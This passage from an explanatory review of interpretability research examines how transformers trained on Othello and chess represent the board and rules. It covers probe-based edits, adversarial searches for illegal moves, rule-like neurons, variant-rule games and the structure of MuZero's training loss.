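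The network can also undo an edit. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, the next layer changed it back. They had made the edit only at the latest move, and attention was still bringing in information from earlier moves that implied the original board. After they repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped undoing it. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. So an edit to one layer might fail because later layers reversed it, not because the network doesn't use the board.

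The right edit strength also varies. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess model should get exponentially weaker as the game gets longer, or the model stops predicting valid moves. Lee and colleagues report errors near zero in Othello even when they edited several squares at once, with both ordinary linear probes and their tensor product probes. But they tried every combination of ten strengths for each test position, so their result suggests that a strength that works usually exists, without showing that one setting works everywhere.

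The best layer to edit can differ from the one where the probe is most accurate. In about 28,000 tests, Baldwin overwrote the entire residual stream with one calculated from another game's board. This worked best after layers 4 and 5, while probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. In other models the useful layers can be much later. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a 28-layer language model that picks moves on game boards, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. When the activations for one board were replaced with those for its partner at layer 25, the model chose the partner's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 with no replacement and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. It covered only the token position where the model gives its answer, so at those layers the board may still have been represented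 at other positions.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that a trained probe's directions may not match the ones a model uses to make predictions. They avoid probes and instead adjust the activations to make a chosen output more likely and the original one less likely. This steers language models more reliably than earlier methods, but it wouldn't show whether a model uses the board that was read out, because an edit designed to raise the probability of f4 will raise it whether or not the network represents d4.

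### Editing a chess board

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested edits to a chess model's latent representations. They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million games from the chess website Lichess, and 99.9% of its moves were legal. Linear probes for the piece on each square were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, where they got 95% of squares right.

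In each test, Davis and colleagues found the piece that the model was most likely to move and deleted it by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. They then added up the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the board without that piece. Over 498,058 interventions, this total averaged 88.8%, compared with 41.0% without the edit. The "88% success rate" in their abstract is this average probability, not the share of edits that worked.

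A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's direction left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size. Davis and colleagues also tried directions from sparse autoencoders, but these did barely better than no edit.

Deleting the piece that is about to move is a weaker test than the Othello one. On average, the model assigns about 60% of its probability to moving that piece, which becomes illegal once the piece is deleted. Most other legal moves stay legal. An edit that only made the model less likely to start a move from that square, without affecting any representation of a board, could therefore score as high as 88.8%. In the Othello test, the network has to predict newly legal moves on squares the edit didn't touch.

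One example from Davis and colleagues is more convincing. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gives a 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. They edited four squares so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which blocks the e4 pawn. They did not edit e4. The probability of moving the e4 pawn fell to almost nothing, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn was 76%. This is hard to explain unless the model uses the contents of the squares around e4, but it is only one position.

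### Soundness and how to attack it

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether chess models ever break the rules, and whether the board a probe reads from the model is related to any violations.

They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game. In symbols, let W(s) be the set of legal continuations of a sequence s, and let m(s) be the model's choice. The model is sound if

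m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s where W(s) is not empty

A single counterexample proves that a model isn't sound. But soundness doesn't require a model to produce every legal move, so a model that never castled could be sound even though it would be missing a rule. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because learning exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone is impossible in general, while learning to produce only legal ones is possible in theory.

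They trained 24 models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six datasets using four training objectives. Three of the datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million of them). The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million games between people on Lichess. The objectives were:

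- Next token: predict the next part of the move that someone actually played. A move has two parts, the starting square and the destination, plus a third if a pawn is promoted.
- Legal distribution: spread the probability evenly over all legal options for the next part of the move.
- Next token with a joint probe: predict the next part of the move while also training a linear probe to read the board, so that training changes the model to make the board easier to read.
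- Legal distribution with a joint probe.

On ordinary test games, models trained on the smallest datasets chose legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time, and those trained on the largest did so more than 99.7% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then searched for legal games that would make each model fail. An attacking program played White against the model, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its training data. The attacker could make only legal moves, and it succeeded if the model ever replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. They compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

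- The illegal-move attack looks one move ahead and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- The board-state attack picks the move after which the probe's reading of the board is most wrong.
- The detour attack, from earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, picks the legal move that the model considers least likely.
- The other two are baselines: a random legal move, and the legal move that the model considers most likely.

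The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 games in which each attack succeeded against the models trained on random games.

| Random games | Objective | Illegal-move | Board-state | Detour | Random move | Likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Next token | 99.6 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 41.9 |
| 500,000 | Legal distribution | 99.9 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 | Next token, joint probe | 99.6 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 49.3 |
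| 500,000 | Legal distribution, joint probe | 100.0 | 87.2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| 2 million | Next token | 99.9 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 40.8 |
| 2 million | Legal distribution | 100.0 | 85.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| 2 million | Next token, joint probe | 99.7 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 47.6 |
| 2 million | Legal distribution, joint probe | 99.9 | 90.1 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| 10 million | Next token | 97.2 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 67.3 | 17.2 |
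| 10 million | Legal distribution | 99.2 | 81.1 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 million | Next token, joint probe | 97.6 | 52.8 | 39.4 | 69.9 | 19.2 |
| 10 million | Legal distribution, joint probe | 98.8 | 75.7 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

The illegal-move attack succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of these twelve models. None of the 24 models was sound, nor were any of another 24 that used LLaMA, a newer transformer design.

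The model trained to predict the next token in Lichess games was more robust, with the illegal-move attack succeeding in about 39% of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves, the success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. The model had looked more reliable because its games stayed close to ones people play.

Not all of these failures involve an illegal move. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move attack led to an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a wrong prediction that the game was over in 50.2%. No training game lasted more than 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained on the legal distribution, suddenly became unreliable in games longer than that. This probably explains why these models do so badly in the table even against random moves, although they usually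 last longer before they fail.

### Does the probed board explain the errors?

If a model chooses its moves using the board that the probe reads, positions that the probe misreads should also lead to illegal moves. The board-state attack made the probe less accurate, yet it succeeded less often than random moves against all twelve models in the table. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign of a weak causal link between the decoded board and the model's moves.

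Their own figures for game length weaken that argument. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, games lasted 43.9 moves on average under the board-state attack and 106.5 under random play. The attack therefore caused 1.23 failures per 100 moves (0.541 ÷ 43.9), compared with 0.63 for random play. By this measure it beats random play against all twelve models, though sometimes only narrowly. The attack may succeed in fewer games simply because its games end sooner.

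Balogh and Jelasity also used gradients to find two directions in the activations after the final layer: the one that most increases the probe's error and the one that most increases the error in predicting moves. If both predictions relied on the same information, these directions should be similar. In all 24 models they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). A small change in the direction that most increases the probe's error would therefore barely affect the predicted move.

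The joint training results support the same conclusion. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, joint training made the board easier to read, raising the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to essentially 100%. But the model got no better at following the rules, since the share of legal moves on test games stayed at about 99.9% and the illegal-move attack worked just as well.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves caused by the board-state attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read. For models trained on 10 million random games, only 4% to 14% of the illegal moves would have been. So the probe's board was usually accurate enough to rule out the illegal move that the model made.

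All of these results concern the final layer. After it, the network only converts its activations into move scores, so a model that had used the board in layer 6 could still show perpendicular gradients at layer 12. *MetaOthello* (2026), which compares versions of Othello with different rules, similarly notes that an edit after the last layer can only alter the output, not the computation that produced it. Joint training has the same weakness, because the model could encode a board that the probe can read in dimensions that don't affect its choice of moves.

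A model might also represent every piece correctly and still make an illegal move, such as one that exposes its king to check. When Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type, two of the most common were trying to move a piece that can't legally move and more complicated mistakes such as jumping over another piece. Their strongest attack produced these errors especially often. Trying to move from an empty square, or to move the opponent's piece, would be clearer evidence that the model's board was wrong.

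### What would settle the question

The Othello edits show that changing the board in the middle layers of Othello-GPT changes its predicted moves in the way the rules require. They don't show that the network is sound or that it would withstand a determined attack. The chess attacks show that models with excellent scores on ordinary games still break the rules, and that reading a board from the final layer does little to explain why. They don't justify the claim in Balogh and Jelasity's abstract that the extracted boards have "no causal role" in most of the models, because the study never changed a board to see what happened.

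The choice of game probably doesn't explain the difference, since Davis and colleagues edited a chess model successfully. Their model was very similar to one of Balogh and Jelasity's, with 12 layers, the same way of writing moves and training games from Lichess, although it was trained on almost six times as many games, which might matter. Othello-GPT learned from random games and its board is the easiest to edit, so training on random games instead of human ones probably doesn't explain the difference either. The most likely remaining explanations are the layer and the type of test.

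Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, so someone could repeat the edits on them. The experiment would need probes at every layer and an edit strength chosen on separate games. The edits should change which moves are legal for pieces they don't touch, as with the blocked pawn. Random vectors of the same length should serve as a control. If edits in the middle layers produce the right new moves, these models use a board, and the final layer was the wrong place to look. If the edits fail at every layer but work on the model from Davis and colleagues, the models differ, and their training data would be the first thing to investigate. Failure on both would suggest that the 88.8% came mostly from suppressing one piece's moves.

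Researchers could also use the same models to find out what causes the illegal moves. They could take positions where an attack succeeded, read the board from the middle layers and correct any mistakes in it. If the illegal move then disappears, the model was using its board and the board was wrong. If the board was already right, the error comes from how the model gets from the board to a move, or from a shortcut that bypasses the board.

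## Finding the rules that change the board

Even a perfect probe only produces a series of boards. To recover the rules, researchers also have to work out how the network identifies legal moves and how it updates each disc's owner when a move flips discs. So far they have explained legal moves much better than flipping.

Both rules depend on flanking. With squares labelled from the point of view of the player about to move, the legality rule is:

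s is legal = s is empty AND, in at least one direction, the next k squares are "yours" and the square after them is "mine", for some k ≥ 1

Flipping uses the same kind of line, except that it starts at the square a player has just filled, and the k discs in it change owner. A rulebook can therefore define flanking once and use it twice. Othello-GPT seems to do the two jobs in different places, with layers 0 to 4 mostly building the board and layers 5 and 6 picking out legal moves. (Studies of its neurons number the eight layers from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth.)

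### How the network keeps the board up to date

A transformer can't follow a whole game by keeping the latest board and updating it after each move. Attention in one layer can only use what the layers below have computed at earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only after layer 5, layer 6 is the first layer that can use it to process move 21. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, which can be 60. The network has to work from partly computed boards.

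The network represents the change from one board to the next, since a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped. To test whether the network uses this information, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for that square. If the network uses it, the predicted moves should then fit a board where the disc kept its old owner. They mostly did, averaging 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. Editing the disc's owner directly works better, so the network probably doesn't rely on the "flipped" direction alone.

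Cao and colleagues tested the result of flipping more directly. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. The difference between the probe's "mine" and "yours" scores for the disc shifted by 14 between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million. So the represented board follows the flipping rule in these positions, regardless of how it is computed.

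Part of that computation happens in attention. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) found that most attention heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's. They seem to carry each square's colour forward, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This could let the network correct an error in its latest board by averaging over several older ones. Maar rebuilt the attention output from a few directions ("mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average activation) and read the colours of occupied squares from it. These colours matched those read from the real attention output 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. Maar calls this account a rough approximation.

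### A neuron with a rough rule

After attention has brought in the older colours, the MLP in each layer has to account for the new move. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced one such update to a single neuron in layer 1. In official coordinates, its rule is:

IF a player has just filled e8 AND e7 is occupied AND e6 is occupied, THEN shift e7, e6 and e5 towards "yours"

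The shift is towards "yours" because it is now the other player's turn, and any discs the move flipped belong to that player's opponent.

This resembles the flipping rule but leaves out most of it. The neuron responds to whether e7 and e6 are occupied, regardless of who owns them, and doesn't require a disc of the right colour at the far end of the line. A supporting case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examined 50 games to see how often this matters. In six of them, e7 or e6 was empty when a player filled e8, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In another seven, at least one of the two discs should have been "mine", but the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake, sometimes not until layer 4.

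The case study also traces the neuron's inputs. One neuron in layer 0 raises the layer 1 neuron's activation when a player fills e8. Another lowers it if nobody has played e7 yet, and three attention heads supply that information. All of these inputs come directly from the list of moves. The rule is probably so crude because reliable colours aren't available this early in the network. In the position where the neuron was first found, it accounted for about 37% of the update to e6, and about 60% of its own activation came from the move to e8.

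Maar tested whether neurons with more exact rules could explain flipping across the whole board. Each rule specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and a disc at the far end of the line. Maar assigned neurons to a rule if they were clearly more active when it applied. Then, for each move, Maar kept the neurons in a layer whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the rules were right, the kept neurons should have been enough to flip the correct discs. In most layers, keeping them worked no better than replacing every neuron. It worked better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that few were replaced.

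Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, and notes that a bug could also explain it. But Maar tested only exact lines, and the neuron from Lin and colleagues would also fail that test because it fires on boards with no exact line. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a tidy set of exact flipping neurons than against a large collection of approximate ones.

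### Turning neurons into logical formulas

Neurons that identify legal moves are more regular. A square can only become legal through a limited number of lines. The square a6 has 16: four going up the column, one going down, six along the row, four on one diagonal and one on the other. An eight-by-eight board has 1,036 such lines, but 76 start at the four central squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can make a move legal.

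Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that are each active exactly when at least one line from a group is present. All the lines in a group make the same move legal. They found 610 such neurons with an F1 score above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 cover 75% of all 1,036 lines, or 91% if the threshold is lowered to 0.9. The total of 1,036 seems to include lines for moves onto the four central squares, which are never legal because those squares are filled from the start. If so, the neurons cover 81% and 98% of the remaining lines.

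Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. Their method has four steps:

1. Record a neuron's activation at every move in 6,000 games, along with the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the activation. The tree asks up to four yes-or-no questions, such as "is b5 yours?", and each sequence of answers leads to a predicted value.
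3. Divide the predicted values into high ("on") and low ("off").
4. Write each route to an "on" value as a list of conditions joined by AND, then join the routes with OR.

The result is a logical formula for when the neuron is active. Researchers can also search in the other direction, by giving the tool a set of conditions and getting back the neurons whose formulas they satisfy. One of Singh and colleagues' sample queries, in official coordinates, is:

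a6 is empty AND b5 is yours AND c4 is mine

This applies after the moves c4, c5, c6, b5, with Black to play:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| **5** | | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | |
| **6** | | | ● | | | |

Black is to move, so black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours". Square a6 is empty, b5 is white and c4 is black, so a6 is legal because a disc there would flank b5 on the diagonal. Nothing else makes a6 legal here. A neuron whose formula consists of these three conditions should be active and raise the probability of a6. If c4 were white, the neuron should be inactive, and a6 would be illegal unless the diagonal continued to a black disc on d3 or beyond, a case that needs a separate AND formula.

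Singh and colleagues score each tree by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) score above 0.7. Trees do better than two simpler methods, and the rule-like neurons are most common in layers 5 and 6. Some of the remaining neurons might follow rules that are too long for these trees. A line with three or more flanked discs has at least five conditions, and a tree with four questions can't check them all. Of the 960 useful lines, 428 are that long, though they come up less often in play.

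A formula could predict a neuron's activity without showing what the neuron does for the network. To test whether their trees captured this role, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the trees' outputs, in up to seven layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead switched the same neurons off or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

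The second experiment tested individual lines. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square lines that each make it legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose formulas matched the first line, then compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the second line, the control, was present.

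| Effect on the legal square | All squares, matching line | All squares, control line | Outer 48 squares, matching line | Outer 48 squares, control line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly affect the lines their formulas describe more than the control lines. But the "5-10 fold" difference in the abstract fits only some of these measures on the outer squares, and the average drop in probability is about twice as large for the described lines as for the control lines. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. This fits an earlier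 result from Lin and colleagues, who switched off line-detecting neurons in layers 3 to 6 one at a time and changed the move's probability by only 1.5% on average. Switching off such a neuron in layer 7 raised the probability by 15%, so the last layer seems to lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to even them out.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that rules are clearest in the late layers. Zhang trained a six-layer network on six-by-six Othello and replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a layer of 8,192 features that reproduces the MLP's output using only a few features at a time. Decision trees described 58.1% of first-layer features almost perfectly (F1 score above 0.99), but only 1.8% of last-layer features.

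The standard explains part of the difference. At an F1 score of 0.9, trees describe 71% of the last layer's features, though many of those trees are too large for a person to understand. The networks and units also differ. Many of the simplest early features record facts such as "nobody has played on this square yet", which is information about the list of moves rather than a rule. In the fifth layer, most of the features that Zhang couldn't explain appeared to compute which discs flip and in which directions. Researchers can therefore explain a high percentage of features and still miss the rules they most want.

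Zhang also tested a few features by editing them. When Zhang replaced the feature for the latest move with the feature for a different move, the model's probability for a move that was legal only after the substituted one rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six of these experiments used the same game, so they are better evidence of what such features can do than of how often they do it.

### Do many local rules add up to the general rule?

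Lin and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT probably uses "a bag of independent heuristics", though they can't rule out that it also contains a single concise algorithm. Their main evidence is that the rules they found are local. The neuron for e8 has no counterparts elsewhere on the board, whereas the real flipping rule is the same everywhere.

One commenter on their post objected that any algorithm might look like this inside a transformer. A program that checks for legal moves would loop over squares and directions, but if all those checks ran at once on separate hardware, an observer would see hundreds of unrelated local tests and no loop. The commenter borrowed a criterion from the theory of circuits, under which a collection of parallel checks counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them.

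Legality does quite well by this criterion. The flanking formula generates exactly 960 useful lines, and the network has neurons that detect nearly all of them with reasonable accuracy. Flipping does much worse on current evidence. No known short description generates the rules for e8 and its neighbours, and the e8 rule is wrong in 7 of the 50 games.

On an eight-by-eight board, a complete list of lines and the general rule allow the same moves. They would differ on a ten-by-ten board, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so nobody can test it there. The difference should instead appear in the network's mistakes. A network with a separate check for each line could get one line wrong while handling the same pattern correctly elsewhere, whereas an error in a single shared rule should appear all over the board. Lin and colleagues suggest studying the network's illegal moves,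 and a cluster of errors on a few lines would strongly support their view that it checks each line separately.

A list of 960 lines would still be very useful to someone recovering the rules of an unfamiliar game. They would probably notice that the lines are copies of one pattern and replace the list with a sentence. In Othello that sentence would be correct, but it would describe the network less faithfully than the list does, because it would leave out any gaps or errors in what the network learned.

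### What happens after an illegal move

Unlike Singh and colleagues, who started from the network's parts, Cao and colleagues broke the rules on purpose and looked for signs of this in the activations. They first measured how often the network produces illegal moves on its own. When they sampled 1,000 games from its predicted probabilities, 115 contained an illegal move. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate of 0.01%, but they counted only the network's top prediction at each move. Sampling can select a less likely move at each of the nearly 60 moves in a complete game.

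For their main test, they took 800 real games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, keeping the earlier moves the same. The illegal moves were of the three kinds defined earlier: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without flanking anything, and playing a move legal only for the opponent. They then trained linear probes to classify the move from the activations after layer 5.

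The probe for legal versus illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was worst at recognising moves onto occupied squares, even though emptiness is the easiest fact to read from the board. This is possibly because the square is occupied after the move whether or not it was empty before, so the violation is no longer visible on the new board.

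Cao and colleagues also found that the probe's directions for the different violations point away from each other. They attribute this to the fact that a move can't break two of these rules at once. But before comparing the directions, they subtracted the average direction from each one, and that alone makes the resulting directions point apart on average.

These probes learned from labels that came from the real rules, so they can't discover a rule that nobody knows. Cao and colleagues therefore built a second detector that uses no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. If z_t is the vector of 512 activations after layer 5 at move t, the step length is

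d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Steps are naturally longer at some points in a game than at others, so the detector compares each one with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at the same move number in legal games:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

The minus sign means that an unusually short step gets a high value. Finally, the detector compares the four values starting at move t with the four before it:

S_t = √2 × [average of g_t to g_{t+3} − average of g_{t−4} to g_{t−1}]

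The factor of √2 would give S_t a standard deviation of 1 if the g values were independent. If the four earlier steps were average (g = 0) and the next four were each half a standard deviation shorter than average (g = 0.5), S_t would be √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. This is above 0.618, the best threshold Cao and colleagues found, so the detector would flag move t as illegal.

It does so much less reliably than the supervised probe. Its AUROC is 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Comparing two legal moves gives about 0.5, as it should. Measuring the steps between sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUROC to 0.75 with the best of eight designs, a gated sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues chose that design using the same 500 games on which they report its score, so 0.75 may be slightly optimistic.

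At the chosen threshold, the detector on raw activations catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. If one move in a hundred were illegal, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The network's output one move earlier is a better way to spot illegal moves in Othello, since it gives them almost no probability. The detector is more interesting as evidence that the activations change differently after an illegal move, a difference it picks up without being told the rules.

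The reason the steps are shorter is unclear. A legal move always flips at least one disc, while a move that flanks nothing flips none, so the represented board may change less. In that case the detector would be measuring how much the board changes, and it should also give higher scores to legal moves that flip one disc than to legal moves that flip six. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between step length and illegal moves. They leave it to future work to push the activations towards a particular kind of violation and see what happens. Their detector also can't identify which rule a move has broken.

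### Games with the same pieces and different rules

Networks trained only on Othello make it hard to separate the board from the rules, because the two always occur together. *MetaOthello* gets around this by defining a family of games, each with three parts:

game = (starting board, validation rule, update rule)

The validation rule lists the legal moves on a board, and the update rule gives the board that follows a move. Three variants accompany the ordinary game, called Classic:

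| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four central discs | Flank at least one disc | Flip every flanked disc |
| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Flip only the two outermost flanked discs in a line |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Next to one of the player's own discs | Remove flanked discs |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Same as Classic, but each token stands for a different square |

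Suppose Black plays a1, with white discs on b1, c1 and d1 and a black disc on e1. In Classic, all three white discs flip. In NoMidFlip, b1 and d1 flip but c1 stays white. The games are identical as long as no line has more than two flanked discs, so many lists of moves are legal in both, and the difference may not matter until well into the game.

*MetaOthello* trained networks like Othello-GPT on pairs of these games, with 20 million games of each kind and no label showing which kind each was. It then trained separate linear probes for the two games in each network and compared their directions by cosine similarity. Two sets of directions can be arranged the same way internally but point different ways, so it also looked for the single rotation in each layer that best aligned one set with the other.

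| Probes compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | About 0.03 | About 0.68 |

The random baseline matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to make even unrelated directions look fairly similar. A score of 0.7 after rotation would mean almost nothing, but the real scores are well above that. For Iago, the team also fitted one rotation to the activations themselves and tested it on new games. Applying it to a Classic game in any of the first seven layers made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

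Edits show that the network uses these shared directions. Using the Classic probe to change a disc in a DelFlank or NoMidFlip game worked nearly as well as using the probe trained on that game.

### Can the board reveal which rule is in use?

These results suggest that if games with different update rules share nearly the same code for the board, reading the board isn't enough to identify the rule.

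We can't recover the rules for how moves change the board from a probe's directions or from any single board. Someone who knew only which direction stands for "c1 is mine" couldn't tell whether flanked discs flip or disappear. A mid-game position might rule out some histories, but it doesn't determine what the next move will do to the board.

It doesn't work for a sequence of boards. In the example above, comparing c1 before and after Black plays a1 distinguishes Classic from NoMidFlip. Decoded boards can therefore reveal an update rule, just as watching a real game can. However, for a list of moves that is legal in both games, the trained network represents information about two different boards. Researchers compute a probe's training labels from the rules of one game, and that choice determines which board the probe is trained to decode. If a decoded sequence obeys the Classic rule, this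 may partly reflect the choice of Classic labels, so researchers need to check that NoMidFlip labels don't work equally well.

The mixed network's boards for the two games also differ slightly. The directions for a square differ more between Classic and NoMidFlip when the games are more likely to disagree about its content. By the last layer, the probability of disagreement explains 95% of the variation in how different the directions are. From layer 5 onwards (*MetaOthello* counts layers from 1), a linear probe can also identify which game is in progress with about 90% accuracy. So the activations contain information about the rule, but most of it is separate from the shared board.

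The team traced this information through three components. The layer 4 MLP responds to squares whose contents would differ between the two games and writes almost nothing about the rest. A single attention head in layer 5 then passes the signal to the layer 5 MLP, which uses it. To test this path, the team took move sequences that were legal in both games and measured the probability the model gave to next moves legal in only one. Before any edits, 48% of that probability went to the moves legal in Classic. Pushing all three components towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Editing a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

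This is the clearest case so far of researchers locating something that controls which rules a network follows. The path selects between two update rules, but finding it doesn't show how either rule works. In an earlier experiment, pushing the layer 5 activations towards NoMidFlip made the predicted moves fit that game better but barely changed the decoded NoMidFlip board, even on squares where the two games' boards differ. The network seems to keep information about both boards and change how much each contributes to its predictions.

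When two games diverge quickly, the network doesn't keep both sets of rules. After 10 moves, only about 19 of the 20 million DelFlank games would still be legal in Classic, so training offers almost no reward for handling sequences that fit both games. On these rare sequences, the Classic probe reads 99% of squares correctly at layer 5, while the DelFlank probe reads only 67%. Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, but a similar push at layer 5 had essentially no effect on the moves. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could miss a set of rules that the network had already discarded.

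The team trained each network only once, with one architecture and equal numbers of games from each pair. More importantly for rule recovery, the networks contain a signal that distinguishes the rules because they were trained on two conflicting games. A network trained on one game has no second rule to distinguish, so the researcher would have to compare boards before and after each move or go back to examining the neurons.

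## What MuZero's learned model has to contain

MuZero's dynamics network updates the latent state after each imagined move. It is trained only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and move choices. A fact about the environment that affects none of these can be missing from the model or wrong in it, and then no decoding method can recover it. So it helps to work out what training requires before decoding the model.

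### Three networks and a search

MuZero trains three networks together:

- The representation network h turns the observations so far into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k).
- The prediction network f takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

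A policy gives a probability for each action, and a value is the expected discounted sum of later rewards. The number k counts imagined steps. Real observations enter only through h, and after that the model takes its own output as input. In chess, h receives the last 100 board positions, so the whole position is available at the start, but later latent states can omit facts about it.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search of 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation has three stages:

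1. Selection: start from s⁰ and keep following the action with the highest score until reaching one that the search hasn't tried.
2. Expansion: use g to compute the latent state and reward that follow this action, use f to compute a policy and value there, and add the new state to the tree.
3. Backup: combine the rewards along the path with the value at its end, and update the average value of each action on the path.

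The score of action a in latent state s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy prior, the probability that f gives the action. N(s) counts the visits to all actions from s, N(s, a) counts the visits to action a, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.1 gets a bonus of about 1.25, so the search will soon try it. An untried action with a prior of 0.001 gets about 0.0125, and the search will probably never try it. When the simulations are over, MuZero favours the actions with the most visits.

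### The loss, term by term

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the position at time t, and unrolls the dynamics network through the next five actions that it really took. The loss adds up the errors at each step:

loss = Σ_{k=0}^{5} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

- The reward term l^r compares the predicted reward with the reward u that the agent received. MuZero omits this term in board games, which have no rewards before the end.
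- The value term l^v compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games z is the final result. In Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what comes after them.
- The policy term l^p compares the predicted policy with π, the share of visits that the search gave each action when the agent reached that position.
- The last term penalises large weights θ (its c is a different constant from the one in the search).

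MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition function has no explicit target in this loss.

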